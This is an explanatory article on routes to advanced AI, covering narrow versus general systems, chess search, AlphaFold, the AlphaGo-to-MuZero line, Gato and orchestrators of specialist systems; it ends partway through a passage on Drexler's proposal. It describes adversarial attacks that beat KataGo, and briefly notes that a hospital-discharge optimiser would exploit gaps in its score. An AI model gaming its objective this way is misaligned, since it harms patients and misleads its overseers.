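# Routes to Advanced AI: From Focused Systems to General Intelligence, and Why There Is No Accepted Roadmap

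## Narrow systems, general systems and two routes to advanced AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, artificial intelligence with the breadth and level of human cognitive ability. The first successful AI programs could each do only one task, such as playing chess or reading scans. Researchers have long disagreed about how to get from such programs to general ones. Some would start with systems that are strong in one domain, then widen them or join them together. Others would build one broad learner first, then direct it at particular domains. Both approaches have produced working systems. Since 2009 researchers have also drawn up several roadmaps, meaning sequences of milestones from a known starting point to a defined goal, but the field as a whole has accepted none of them.

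A focused system, which much of the literature calls narrow or domain-specific AI, is built for one domain or task. It can be weak or strong, so a mediocre spam filter and an unbeatable chess program are both focused systems. A general system is a single system that can do, or learn to do, tasks across many unrelated domains without being rebuilt.

The condition about rebuilding is the most important part of that definition. IBM's question-answering system Watson did not meet it, even though in 2011 Watson beat two champions of *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show that covers almost every subject. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) points out that to move Watson into insurance or call-centre support, engineers would have had to reprogram much of it and people would have had to score fresh data for it. The paper compares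 this to performing brain surgery on a person before each new sort of task.

### Performance, breadth and learning

When people call an AI system "advanced", they may mean that it performs well, that it covers many domains, or that it learns new ones easily. A system can have one of these properties without the others, and much of the dispute over the two routes is about which property to pursue first.

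The usual distinction between performance and breadth comes from Google DeepMind. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) defines performance, or depth, as how a system compares with people on a given task. The comparison group includes only people who have the skill, which for English prose means fluent, literate adults. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of that group, and "expert" at least the 90th. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a chosen threshold, so a system's breadth is smaller at the expert level than at the competent level. In September 2023 the researchers judged that the chatbots of the day were competent at short essays and simple coding but roughly at the level of an unskilled person on most other tasks. That assessment is long out of date, though the method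 is still useful.

Their chart has just two columns for breadth, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 that generality comes in degrees, and proposed five levels of it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for AI agents, covers the exchange. The objection seems fair, because a program that plays every board game is broader than a chess engine but far from general.

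Morris and colleagues treat the ability to learn new skills as part of generality. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) gives a good reason to keep it separate. Developers can reach almost any level of skill at a known task by writing their own knowledge into the program or by supplying unlimited training data, so the skill is little evidence of what the system could do next. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using abilities that would serve for many other things. A chess program acquires its skill differently, so people are misled when they draw the same conclusion about it. For Chollet, intelligence is how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. He distinguishes degrees of generalisation. An image classifier that sorts unseen photographs of cats and dogs shows local generalisation. A robot that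 could make coffee in any kitchen would show broad generalisation, because it would cope with situations its makers had not foreseen. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones.

| | Performance | Breadth | Learning a new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Far above any human, at chess | One game | None, unless engineers rebuild or retrain it |
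| Protein-structure predictor | Far above any human, at its task | One scientific problem | None, unless engineers rebuild or retrain it |
| Frontier model, late 2026 | Uneven: expert or better on many tasks, weak on some | Most kinds of non-physical work | Fast, on the tests that exist |
| Person | Ordinary at most things, expert at one or two | Human affairs, including physical work | Fast, from little experience |

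The chess and protein rows are nearly identical, even though the protein system matters much more. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and the company's paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes it as having an intuitive understanding of proteins far beyond any human's. The rows are similar because scientific value is separate from the three properties in the table and does not make a system broad.

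The person's row needs a caution too, because people are general only relative to the tasks people care about. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then at Meta, argued for dropping the phrase AGI on these grounds. He said that most possible tasks are beyond an unaided human mind, and that we overlook this because we can only think of tasks we can grasp (the remark appears in *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, a timeline of definitions). *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes the same argument and attributes the confusion partly to self-flattery. The human range is still the sensible yardstick here, since both routes are meant to cover it.

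The evidence for the frontier model's last cell comes mainly from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose mechanics the player has to work out. ARC Prize, the organisation that makes it, counts the actions a player takes as well as the levels completed, because a completion score alone would hide how efficiently the player learned (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). It compares players with the median human on each level (*Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*). In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 97.72% (ARC Prize, *Results*). Inkling 2 Small, a smaller model from the company Thinking Machines, better illustrates why learning needs its own column. It scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest version of the benchmark, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The games are limited as evidence because they isolate abstract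 reasoning, so they do not stand in for a profession, and because the action count leaves out the enormous amount of training that came before the first move.

### The two routes

On the focused-first route, developers reach advanced AI by extending systems that already excel at something. They can widen or combine these systems. Widening means redesigning a focused system so that the same method handles more domains. Combining means keeping the systems separate and adding an orchestrator, a program or model that splits a task, sends the parts to the right systems and merges the results. (The simplest orchestrator is a router, which sends each whole request to one chosen system.) In the slides for a 2008 lecture, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, the Stanford computer scientist Nils Nilsson listed game playing, theorem proving, speech recognition, expert judgment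 and other skills that AI had mastered to some degree. He then asked the question on which combining depends, whether some combination of these skills would "add up" to human-level AI.

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its successors needed fewer human games to learn from and less built-in knowledge of Go, and eventually they did not need to be given the rules. But each trained player played only the games it had trained on. *What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, published in 2021 by the expert panel of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI (AI100), distinguishes the general method for producing the Go player from the narrow player it produced. Widening a method may therefore produce many narrow systems, and whether it would also produce one broad system is a separate question.

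On the general-first route, developers begin by training one system on a very wide range of material. They typically hide part of each example and have the system predict what is missing, so they do not have to label data by hand. They then apply the system to a particular domain by instructing it, showing it examples or fine-tuning it with a comparatively small amount of further training. AI100's panel saw this pattern in the language models of 2021, which could reach the best results on difficult individual tasks with little or no retraining.

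Both routes can produce a system that does many things, so it is not always possible to tell from the finished system which route its builders took. The routes differ in where this breadth comes from. On the focused-first route, people add it by redesigning a system or by choosing parts and joining them, while on the general-first route it comes from training, before anyone has settled on a domain. A general model that calls a chess engine to choose a move still belongs to the general-first route, because the engine improves one skill of a system that was already broad.

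Suppose the aim is an AI that can do all the work of a hospital. A team on the focused-first route might begin with a system that reads chest scans. It could widen that system by extending the same method to other organs and then perhaps to tissue slides. Or it could combine systems, building separate ones for triage, prescribing and bed scheduling and putting an orchestrator over them. Either way, the team would have something useful early, and each part could be very good. But the parts would not cover the work that falls between them, such as noticing that a patient's scan and medication make no sense together when each looks fine alone, talking with a frightened family, or doing any job that nobody had thought to list.

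A team on the general-first route would begin with a broad learner that could, quite soon, take a history, draft a discharge letter, explain a diagnosis and offer an opinion on the scan. It would cover, imperfectly, the gaps that narrow systems leave. But it would lack dependable expert skill in each specialty, and the hospital could not safely rely on it until someone had deepened its skills and tested it, ward by ward. Neither team's system could do a nurse's physical work. Many definitions of AGI, including that of Morris and colleagues, do not require physical ability, so a system could count as AGI and still be unable to run the hospital alone.

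### How the field divided

The founders of AI aimed at general ability. When John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, they started from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) quotes a 1958 speech in which Herbert Simon went further, predicting that the range of problems machines could handle would grow within a "visible future" until it matched the range of the human mind.

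However, researchers who aimed to build general intelligence did not always use general methods. Chollet traces two conceptions of intelligence through this period. Alan Turing had suggested in 1950 that a machine might learn as a child does, starting with little. Marvin Minsky came to see the mind as a large collection of special-purpose programs, which implied that one could build intelligence by writing those programs. Minsky's view prevailed for decades, to the point that AI textbooks often left out learning altogether until the mid-1980s. The idea of building a general mind by combining focused parts is therefore about as old as the ambition to build one, and for a while it was the main plan.

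By the end of the 1960s, on Roitblat's account, most researchers had given up solving everything at once and turned to specific problems, and later to those with economic value, such as detecting cancer in X-ray images. The narrower approach succeeded in chess, where programs won by searching a tree of moves and counter-moves, although Douglas Hofstadter had argued in 1979 that winning would take general intelligence. Nilsson's *Eye on the Prize* (1995) called the products of this era "performance programs", highly competent in small areas. Nilsson's *Routes to the Summit*, written about a decade later, compares the history of AI to a mountaineering expedition. The early successes came on "limited" terrain, and harder ground followed, but the climbing gear proved so useful that many climbers left the mountain for the "green valleys" of biology, business and defence.

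Researchers' motives may have changed less than their work did. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018) thinks that the goal of human-level intelligence attracted most people to the field throughout its first sixty years, and that the trouble was simply how hard it is to achieve.

The term AGI gave the older goal its own name. The physicist Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 article on military technology, but AI researchers took no notice. In the early 2000s Shane Legg suggested it to Ben Goertzel, who needed a title for a book, and they popularized it. They defined it partly by contrast with "narrow AI", the research that produced programs for playing chess, diagnosing diseases or driving cars.

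### Nilsson's argument, and Ngo's distinction

Nilsson made a clear early case for building general systems first in his 2005 article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*. He began by proposing to measure progress by the share of jobs that machines can perform acceptably, reasoning that real human-level AI would imply that machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay. Luke Muehlhauser's *What is AGI?* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that Nilsson asked only whether machines are able to automate these jobs, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as the making of buggy whips did.

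In a passage quoted by Adams and colleagues, Nilsson argued against trying to pass that test by building a special-purpose system for every job. He wanted "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach any of the thousands of jobs humans do. Their built-in capabilities would be minimal "although extensive", and would have to include the ability to improve through learning.

An educable system is attractive because there are so many jobs to cover. The list Nilsson drew on for his 2008 lecture had more than 1,500, from dishwasher and roofer's helper to paralegal and marriage counsellor, and a builder of special-purpose systems would have to start again for each one and whenever a job changed. But the employment test does not favour either route, because it counts jobs done and enough focused systems would pass it. Nilsson's preference rests on the further premise that teaching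 one system a thousand jobs is easier than building a thousand systems. In 2005 nobody had an educable system good enough to test this, whereas special-purpose systems worked. Nilsson seems to have known it was a bet. In the 2008 lecture he listed "educating" simple programs alongside five other approaches and said we would have to wait and see which would succeed.

In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo draws a related distinction between two approaches. In the task-based approach, developers train or design a system for each task. Ngo compares this to electricity, a general technology that people still have to harness separately for every use. In the generalisation-based approach, a system can take on new tasks with little or no training specific to them, because it carries over what it learned elsewhere. Ngo's examples are OpenAI's language models GPT-2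 and GPT-3, which learned to predict the next word and could then do a range of other language tasks. Ngo sees the limit of the task-based approach in jobs like running a company, which are so long and varied that nobody can collect the mass of practice runs a system would need to learn them directly.

Ngo's distinction only partly matches the two routes, because it concerns where a system's competence at a task comes from, while the routes concern the order of development. A combined system whose components each learned their own job is task-based, however many jobs it covers. So is a game-playing method that has been extended to more games but needs fresh training for each one. The distinction also fills in a premise that Nilsson left undeveloped, that skills carry over from one task to another. If they do, teaching the thousandth job should take much less work than teaching the first,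 but otherwise the educable system has no advantage over a collection of specialized systems.

As of late 2026 general models lead the field, and the change has been quick. In September 2021 AI100's panel still described all state-of-the-art AI applications as narrow. In the summer of 2026 the record on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.8% until Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. By November models from three companies were above 97%. The leading developers now train a broad model first and then deepen it in coding, mathematics or medicine. Focused systems remain in wide use, and general models increasingly call on them. Nilsson forecast roughly this arrangement in 1995, when he predicted that generally competent programs would use specialised programs as tools, much as people do.

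## How focused systems work and how far they have been widened

A chess engine beats every human player partly because chess suits computers. The goal never changes, a short list of pieces and squares describes almost everything about a position, and the rules let a program quickly compute the board after any sequence of moves and determine who has won at the end. Developers can therefore focus entirely on finding winning moves. Most strong focused systems rely on some version of these conditions: a fixed goal, a compact description of the domain, a fast way to check or simulate results, and search or training aimed at that goal alone. To widen a system, developers have to find a substitute for whichever condition the next domain lacks, and they have done this much better for some domains than for others.

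### Chess by calculation

In a typical chess position, the player to move has about 35 legal moves. A program that looks six half-moves ahead (three moves by each side) has to search 35⁶ lines of play, or about 1.8 billion. It scores the position at the end of each line and works backwards, assuming that it will always pick the move with the best score and its opponent the move with the worst. Programmers call this procedure minimax. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces the combination of a search function and an evaluation function to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the same design.

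A program can get the same answer with far less work. Suppose it has found that move A leads to a level position at worst. It then turns to move B and finds that the opponent's first reply wins the program's queen. It can skip the other 34 replies, because the opponent can already make B worse than A. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, saves the most work when the program looks at the strongest moves first. If it always does so, the number of final positions to score falls from 35⁶ to 35³ + 35³ − 1, or 85,749.

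Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, while *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) puts the human rate at two. At Deep Blue's speed, the full six-half-move search would take nine seconds, and the ideally pruned one less than a thousandth of a second. The saving grows with depth. A search of twelve half-moves would take more than 500 years in full and about 18 seconds with ideal pruning. Perfect move ordering would let pruning roughly double how far ahead a program can look in the same time, but no real program orders its moves perfectly.

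The rest of a traditional engine is knowledge of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the parts of Stockfish, an open-source program that won a leading computer championship in 2016. Stockfish scored a position by adding up features people had written down, such as material, pawn structure and king safety, each multiplied by a weight. This sum is unreliable in the middle of an exchange of pieces, so the program first played out the pending captures. It used rules of thumb to search the most promising moves first, which makes pruning effective. It took its opening moves from a book, and when only six pieces remained it looked up the perfect move in a table. Deep Blue's engineers had likewise set out to put every evaluation term in the chess books onto their chip.

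The search method carries over to similar games, and the strongest programs for shogi (Japanese chess) used it too. But someone has to write new knowledge for each domain, because a table of what a knight is worth on each square is no help in Go or medicine.

### AlphaFold, a learned system with no opponent

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, and the chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold, which predicts these shapes, has a fixed goal (the position of every atom) and a compact input (a string of letters, one for each amino acid), but it lacks a fast simulator. Physicists can simulate folding atom by atom, but far too slowly for most proteins, and measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold's developers instead relied on shapes that biologists had already measured and deposited in the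 Protein Data Bank, a public archive started in 1971. It held more than 100,000 shapes by the time DeepMind trained the system. During training, the network predicts a shape that biologists already know, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to reduce the error.

The version that DeepMind published in 2021, AlphaFold 2, works in stages:

1. It searches databases for similar sequences from other organisms and lines them up. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one tends to come with a compensating mutation in the other. Letters that change together are therefore a clue that two parts of the chain lie close to each other.
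2. It builds two tables, one of the aligned sequences and one with an entry for every pair of amino acids in the protein. A network of 48 blocks refines both tables together. Some of its operations work on triangles: if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C, and the entries have to agree.
3. A second network treats each amino acid as a small rigid piece, and moves and turns the pieces until they form a folded chain.
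4. The system feeds the result back in and repeats the process a few times. It also estimates how reliable its prediction is for each amino acid.

The main test came in 2020 at CASP, a contest to predict newly measured protein shapes that the organisers withhold until the predictions are in. AlphaFold's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, and the next best entrant's was 2.8. DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. In 2024 two of its researchers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

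AlphaFold owes much of this to half a century of laboratory work that happened to be public and in a standard format, and few other sciences have a comparable archive. Its method also limits it. Accuracy drops when the databases hold fewer than about 30 related sequences, and the 2021 system gives one still picture of a molecule that may move between several shapes in nature. In 2024 DeepMind widened the system with AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. To do this, the developers had to replace the stage that builds the shape with a generative model, which sometimes produces false orderly structure in regions that have none. AlphaFold 3 still predicts only molecular structure.

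### Where focused systems break

A program can be far above human level on average and still make mistakes that a beginner would not. The best evidence comes from Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. A group of stones with no empty points next to it is removed from the board.

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself, and it searches ahead before each move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it. This adversary trained by playing repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. When KataGo played without search, an early version of the adversary won by getting it to pass too soon, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. After the team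 blocked this trick with a simple rule about passing, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

They repeated the attack on the patched program and found a deeper flaw. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

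The adversary is a poor Go player, and amateurs beat it. One member of the team, a strong player, learned its strategy from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions of this kind. The original adversary stopped winning almost entirely, but after further training it won 47% of games against the repaired program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They found an unrelated exploit against the December 2023 version of KataGo, which had trained on many more ring positions. In this exploit the program gives away two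 stones for nothing, and an adversary using it won 91% of games at a modest search setting. With heavy search, a new variant of the ring attack still beat the May 2024 version 56% of the time.

Their second defence was an arms race, in which attacker and defender took turns training for nine rounds. The final defender beat nearly every attack it had seen. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. This defence made attacks harder but did not make the defender safe. For the third defence, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design caused the blind spot. The new program lost 78% of games to a ring attack.

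Tseng and colleagues ruled out the network design as the cause and suspect self-play, because a program that only meets an opponent with its own habits may never explore the positions where those habits fail. They infer this by elimination and allow that a much deeper network might behave differently. Image classifiers and large language models also fail under deliberate attack, so the problem is not limited to focused systems. But Go should have been an easy case, since the legal moves are few, winning is well defined, and the program is far better than any human. Even so, its narrow task and very high average level of play did not make it reliable.

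### From AlphaGo to MuZero

The best-documented case of widening a focused system is a series of four game-playing programs that DeepMind built between 2015 and 2019. Each program after the first worked without something that people had supplied to earlier ones.

| Program | What people no longer supplied | What people still supplied | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2015–16) | A hand-written formula for judging positions | Expert games, hand-made descriptions of the board, the rules of Go | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
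| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Expert games and hand-made board descriptions | The rules and scoring of Go, the board's grid and symmetries | Beat the version that played Lee Sedol 100–0 |
| AlphaZero (2017) | The symmetries, and most tuning for each game | The rules of each game, an encoding of its board and moves | Beat the leading programs in chess, shogi and Go |
| MuZero (2019) | The rules used inside the search | Rewards, an environment to play in, the legal moves in the current position | Matched AlphaZero and set a record on 57 Atari video games |

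The chess recipe worked badly for Go because Go has many more legal moves and nobody had written a good formula for judging its positions. By Plaat's account, Go programs had stayed around strong amateur level for years, and specialists expected to wait at least ten more for one of grandmaster strength. AlphaGo replaced most of the formula with two neural networks. One learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved by playing, and the other estimated who would win from a given position. Both guided a Monte Carlo tree search, which samples promising lines of play instead of trying every move.

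*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a simpler and stronger design, AlphaGo Zero. Its single network takes in a board position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Each run of the search starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average result of that move so far. U is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the probability the network gives the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The search therefore begins with moves the network rates highly and shifts towards those that turn out well. When a run reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the search updates the averages along the path. After 1,600 runs, which take about 0.4 seconds, the program favours the moves the search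 has tried most.

The training method follows from one observation: the search usually picks a better move than the network's first guess. AlphaGo Zero plays against itself, using the search for both sides, and the network then learns to imitate the search. The training algorithm minimises

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result of the game (+1 or −1) and v is the network's prediction of it. The search's move probabilities are π and the network's are p, so the second term is smallest when the two agree. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small. A better network makes the search better, which in turn gives the network a better player to imitate.

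After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. Two other comparisons better show the value of human knowledge. AlphaGo Master used the same algorithm and type of network but started from expert games and hand-made features. A longer-trained AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11. DeepMind also trained an identical network purely to predict expert moves. This network predicted them more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. In Go, human games helped a program start quickly but then seem to have held it back.

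AlphaGo Zero was still a Go program, and Silver and colleagues list the knowledge that would have to be replaced to adapt it to another game. AlphaZero, two months later, made most of those replacements. Rotating the board does not change a game of Go, so AlphaGo Zero used rotated positions as extra training data. AlphaZero did not, because chess pawns move only forwards and a rotated chess position is not equivalent. It also predicted an expected score rather than a chance of winning, since chess games can end in a draw. The settings were the same for chess, shogi and Go, apart from random noise that the developers scaled to the number of legal moves.

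AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing the rest. It examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, relying on its neural network for much of what earlier engines had done by brute search. Chess programmers objected that match conditions such as a fixed minute per move had handicapped Stockfish. DeepMind answered some of the objections in 2018 with a match of 1,000 games, in which AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network for judging positions but kept its alpha-beta search, and Stockfish has won most of the major computer championships since.

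Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, so the training method became more general while each trained player was still limited to one game. AI100's panel drew this distinction between the method and the systems it produces.

AlphaZero could search only because it had a perfect simulator of each game's rules, and few real tasks come with one. The last step was to learn a substitute. MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) present in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, does this with three functions. The first turns recent board positions or screen images into an internal state, a set of numbers with no prescribed meaning. The second takes an internal state and a possible action, and produces the next internal state and the immediate reward. The third estimates good moves and the likely outcome from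 an internal state. The search runs entirely on these internal states, which need only enough information to predict rewards, outcomes and good moves, not enough to redraw the board.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. On the 57 Atari games, a standard test on which earlier planning programs had done poorly, its median score was about 20 times that of human testers, and it beat the previous best program on 42 of the games. Its search worked without the rules, but a real game still enforced them during play, reported the rewards and listed the legal moves at each turn. The Atari result took 20 billion frames of play, which is more than ten years at the console's 60 frames a second. The learned model was less accurate for Atari than for Go, and longer searches soon stopped improving its play. The 2019 version could not handle games with hidden information,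 such as poker, or model chance events.

Later researchers took up some of these problems. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites a version of MuZero for environments with chance and another that controls the data rate in video compression. Compression suits the method well because a computer can measure both file size and picture quality.

### Gato: many tasks in one network

MuZero learned a new set of weights for each game. DeepMind's Gato, which Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) describe in *A Generalist Agent*, was the best-known attempt of its time to train a single set of weights on many tasks. It converts words, patches of images, button presses and the movements of a robot's joints into one stream of tokens, the numbered units that language models process. One network of 1.2 billion parameters learns to predict the next piece of text or the next action. Given a demonstration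 of the task at the start, the same network could play Atari games, caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

Gato learned games and control tasks mostly by imitating specialist programs. For nearly every simulated task, its developers first trained a strong single-purpose program and recorded it in action to produce training data. Gato scored more than half of what the specialist scored on over 450 of 604 tasks, but it rarely matched the specialist. It reached average human level on 23 Atari games, while a network of the same design and size trained only on Atari did so on 44 of 51. The developers expected a larger network to narrow the gap, and performance improved steadily across the three sizes they compared. But they had kept Gato small so that it could control a robot in real time.

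A general system should also learn new tasks faster because of what it already knows. To test this, Reed and colleagues withheld four tasks from training, then gave versions of the network with different earlier training a limited number of demonstrations of each. On two simulated control tasks, swinging up a pole and assembling parts with a robot arm, the version trained on all the remaining data learned best. The version trained only on text and pictures did no better than a network trained from scratch on the pole task, and did worse on the assembly task. On a 3D game of collecting apples, earlier training on similar games was enough, and more varied training brought no visible improvement. On the Atari game Boxing, the network trained from scratch beat all the others. Earlier training did help, but mostly when it included closely related tasks.

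The robot results were better. Gato was trained on examples of a robot arm stacking red blocks on blue ones. After 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, plus some simulated examples, it succeeded at the new task 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch on that task succeeded once in 200 attempts. This is a real gain, though the two tasks differ only in which blocks the arm picks up and where it puts them.

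Gato's successors took two directions. *RoboCat* (2023) narrowed the aim to handling objects with robot arms and adapted to new tasks through further training. Other projects built on existing models of text and images. *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) attributes this shift to the cost of training from scratch, though it still credits Gato with the most diverse set of decision-making tasks. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes an agent made by further training one of these existing models on robot control, games and software use. The agent beat or came close to specialist systems on many tests. It succeeded 83% of the time at picking up objects in unfamiliar simulated rooms, which was better than a specialist program with direct access to the simulator's exact data. By then the breadth came mostly from the underlying model, so this line of work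 had in effect moved to the general-first route.

### Why widening stalled

Between 2015 and 2019 DeepMind went from a program for one board game to a method that worked on three board games and 57 video games, and each step required less human input. This showed that a focused method can extend beyond its first domain. In all 60 games, however, the score or winner is reported automatically, and a program can restart the game any number of times. AlphaZero, for example, played 44 million games of chess against itself during training.

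Many valuable tasks have neither property. One is deciding when a hospital patient can go home. A program cannot practise on 44 million patients, so it would need either a realistic simulator of patients, which does not exist, or a large archive of past decisions, which would show what doctors did but not what would have happened if they had decided differently. Even with a simulator, somebody would have to define success. A short stay, a low chance of readmission, the patient's own wishes and the need for the bed can conflict. A program that optimises a score will exploit whatever the score leaves out, so a slightly wrong definition could harm patients.

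The method spread to fields where a computer can check the answer, including mathematics, where AlphaProof learned from a program that verifies formal proofs. Elsewhere, each new domain required another redesign, with no guarantee that an architecture built for one part of intelligence would extend to the rest.

More recent work has eased part of the problem. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) argues that an agent should acquire reusable knowledge of objects, physics and the consequences of actions, and adapt it to the situation, instead of learning a separate model for every task. This goes further than MuZero's learned model, because one such model could serve many tasks. But in the paper's formal definition, each task has its own reward function, which for a robot might combine success, speed, energy use and safety. Someone still has to choose those components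 and decide how much each one counts.

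## Combining focused systems into a more general one

Combining focused systems avoids the redesign that slowed attempts to widen a single one. Developers leave each system as it is and add an orchestrator, so they can cover a new domain by adding a new system. The orchestrator becomes the difficult part, because it has to handle the whole request while each focused system covers only a piece of it.

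### One request through an orchestrator

A hospital committee deciding whether to start prescribing a new drug for diabetic kidney disease needs several kinds of expertise. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) uses drug evaluation as an example of such requests and describes a workflow for handling them. Each step in the workflow can fail in a different way.

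The orchestrator first has to make a vague question precise by specifying which patients it covers, at what stage of the disease, and which existing treatment the drug is compared with. It can get missing details from the committee or look them up. It then splits the question into parts, such as how the drug acts on its target, what the trials found, how the drug affects the kidneys and heart, and what the guidelines and the law allow. The most serious failure at this stage is leaving something out. For example, many of these patients also take blood pressure medicine. If none of the parts covers that combination, the specialists are unlikely to raise it, because each answers only the question it receives.

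Next, the orchestrator matches each part with a system. A fixed list would work for ten specialists but not for thousands. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, suggests a method that online shops already use to match customers with products. This method represents each task and each specialist as a long list of numbers, and training adjusts the lists until each specialist's list is close to those of the tasks it does well. The orchestrator then chooses the nearest specialist. But there is always a nearest one, even when none is suitable, so a system trained on adults might receive a question about teenagers and answer it anyway. Its confidence would not reliably reveal the problem, just as KataGo's did not during the ring attack.

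Some parts of a task can run at the same time, but others depend on earlier results. A pharmacology system, for example, cannot judge whether a dose is safe until it has data on the patients' kidney function. The orchestrator therefore has to plan the order of the work. It also has to decide how much of each result to pass on, because each system sees only the messages it receives, whereas a system working alone keeps everything it has read in one memory. If the kidney report is shortened to "moderately reduced function", the pharmacology system will not have the number it needs to calculate the dose.

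Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured such errors in teams of AI agents, which are language models that work in steps, use tools and react to the results. Single agents failed to use something they had already established at rates of 15.8% to 25.2%, depending on the setting. The rate was 8.3% in teams whose orchestrator reviewed every result, so passing work between agents need not lose information. But teams also made mistakes that a single agent cannot, such as misreading each other's messages. These occurred at a rate of 1.8% in the orchestrated teams and 12.4% in a design that also let agents consult each other directly.

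The specialist systems may then give conflicting answers. For example, the pharmacology system might rate the standard dose as safe while the kidney system rates it as unsafe. Belova and colleagues propose a debate in which each specialist has to justify its answer from an explicit store of facts about its field. This should work if one of them has made a mistake. But both could be right about different patients if the pharmacology system's answer assumes healthy kidneys. The orchestrator would then have to detect that they had answered different questions. A majority vote could make things worse by overruling the only system with the relevant information.

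Finally, the orchestrator merges the results and checks the answer. Belova and colleagues want this check to rely on outside sources, such as clinical guidelines and lists of patients who should not take the drug, as well as the model that wrote the answer. If doubt remains, the system should refer the question to a person. Skipping the check hurts performance. When Kim and colleagues had several agents work separately and joined their answers without comparing them, the teams completed 37.0% of tasks, while a single agent completed 46.6%. Guidelines may not yet cover a new drug, though, so the check would be weakest where the committee most needs it.

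### Three proposals

In Drexler's proposal, Comprehensive AI Services, a service is any AI system that performs a task, such as translating a document. Narrower services can be combined into complex ones, with some services coordinating the rest. Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space and each service as a tile covering part of it. If a task falls in a gap between tiles, a service that develops new services can fill the gap, although the first use will be slow and expensive because the new system needs data and training. Drexler would count a collection that can keep adding skills in this way as general intelligence, even if no single agent in it had all the skills. Safety was much of the proposal's appeal for Drexler.

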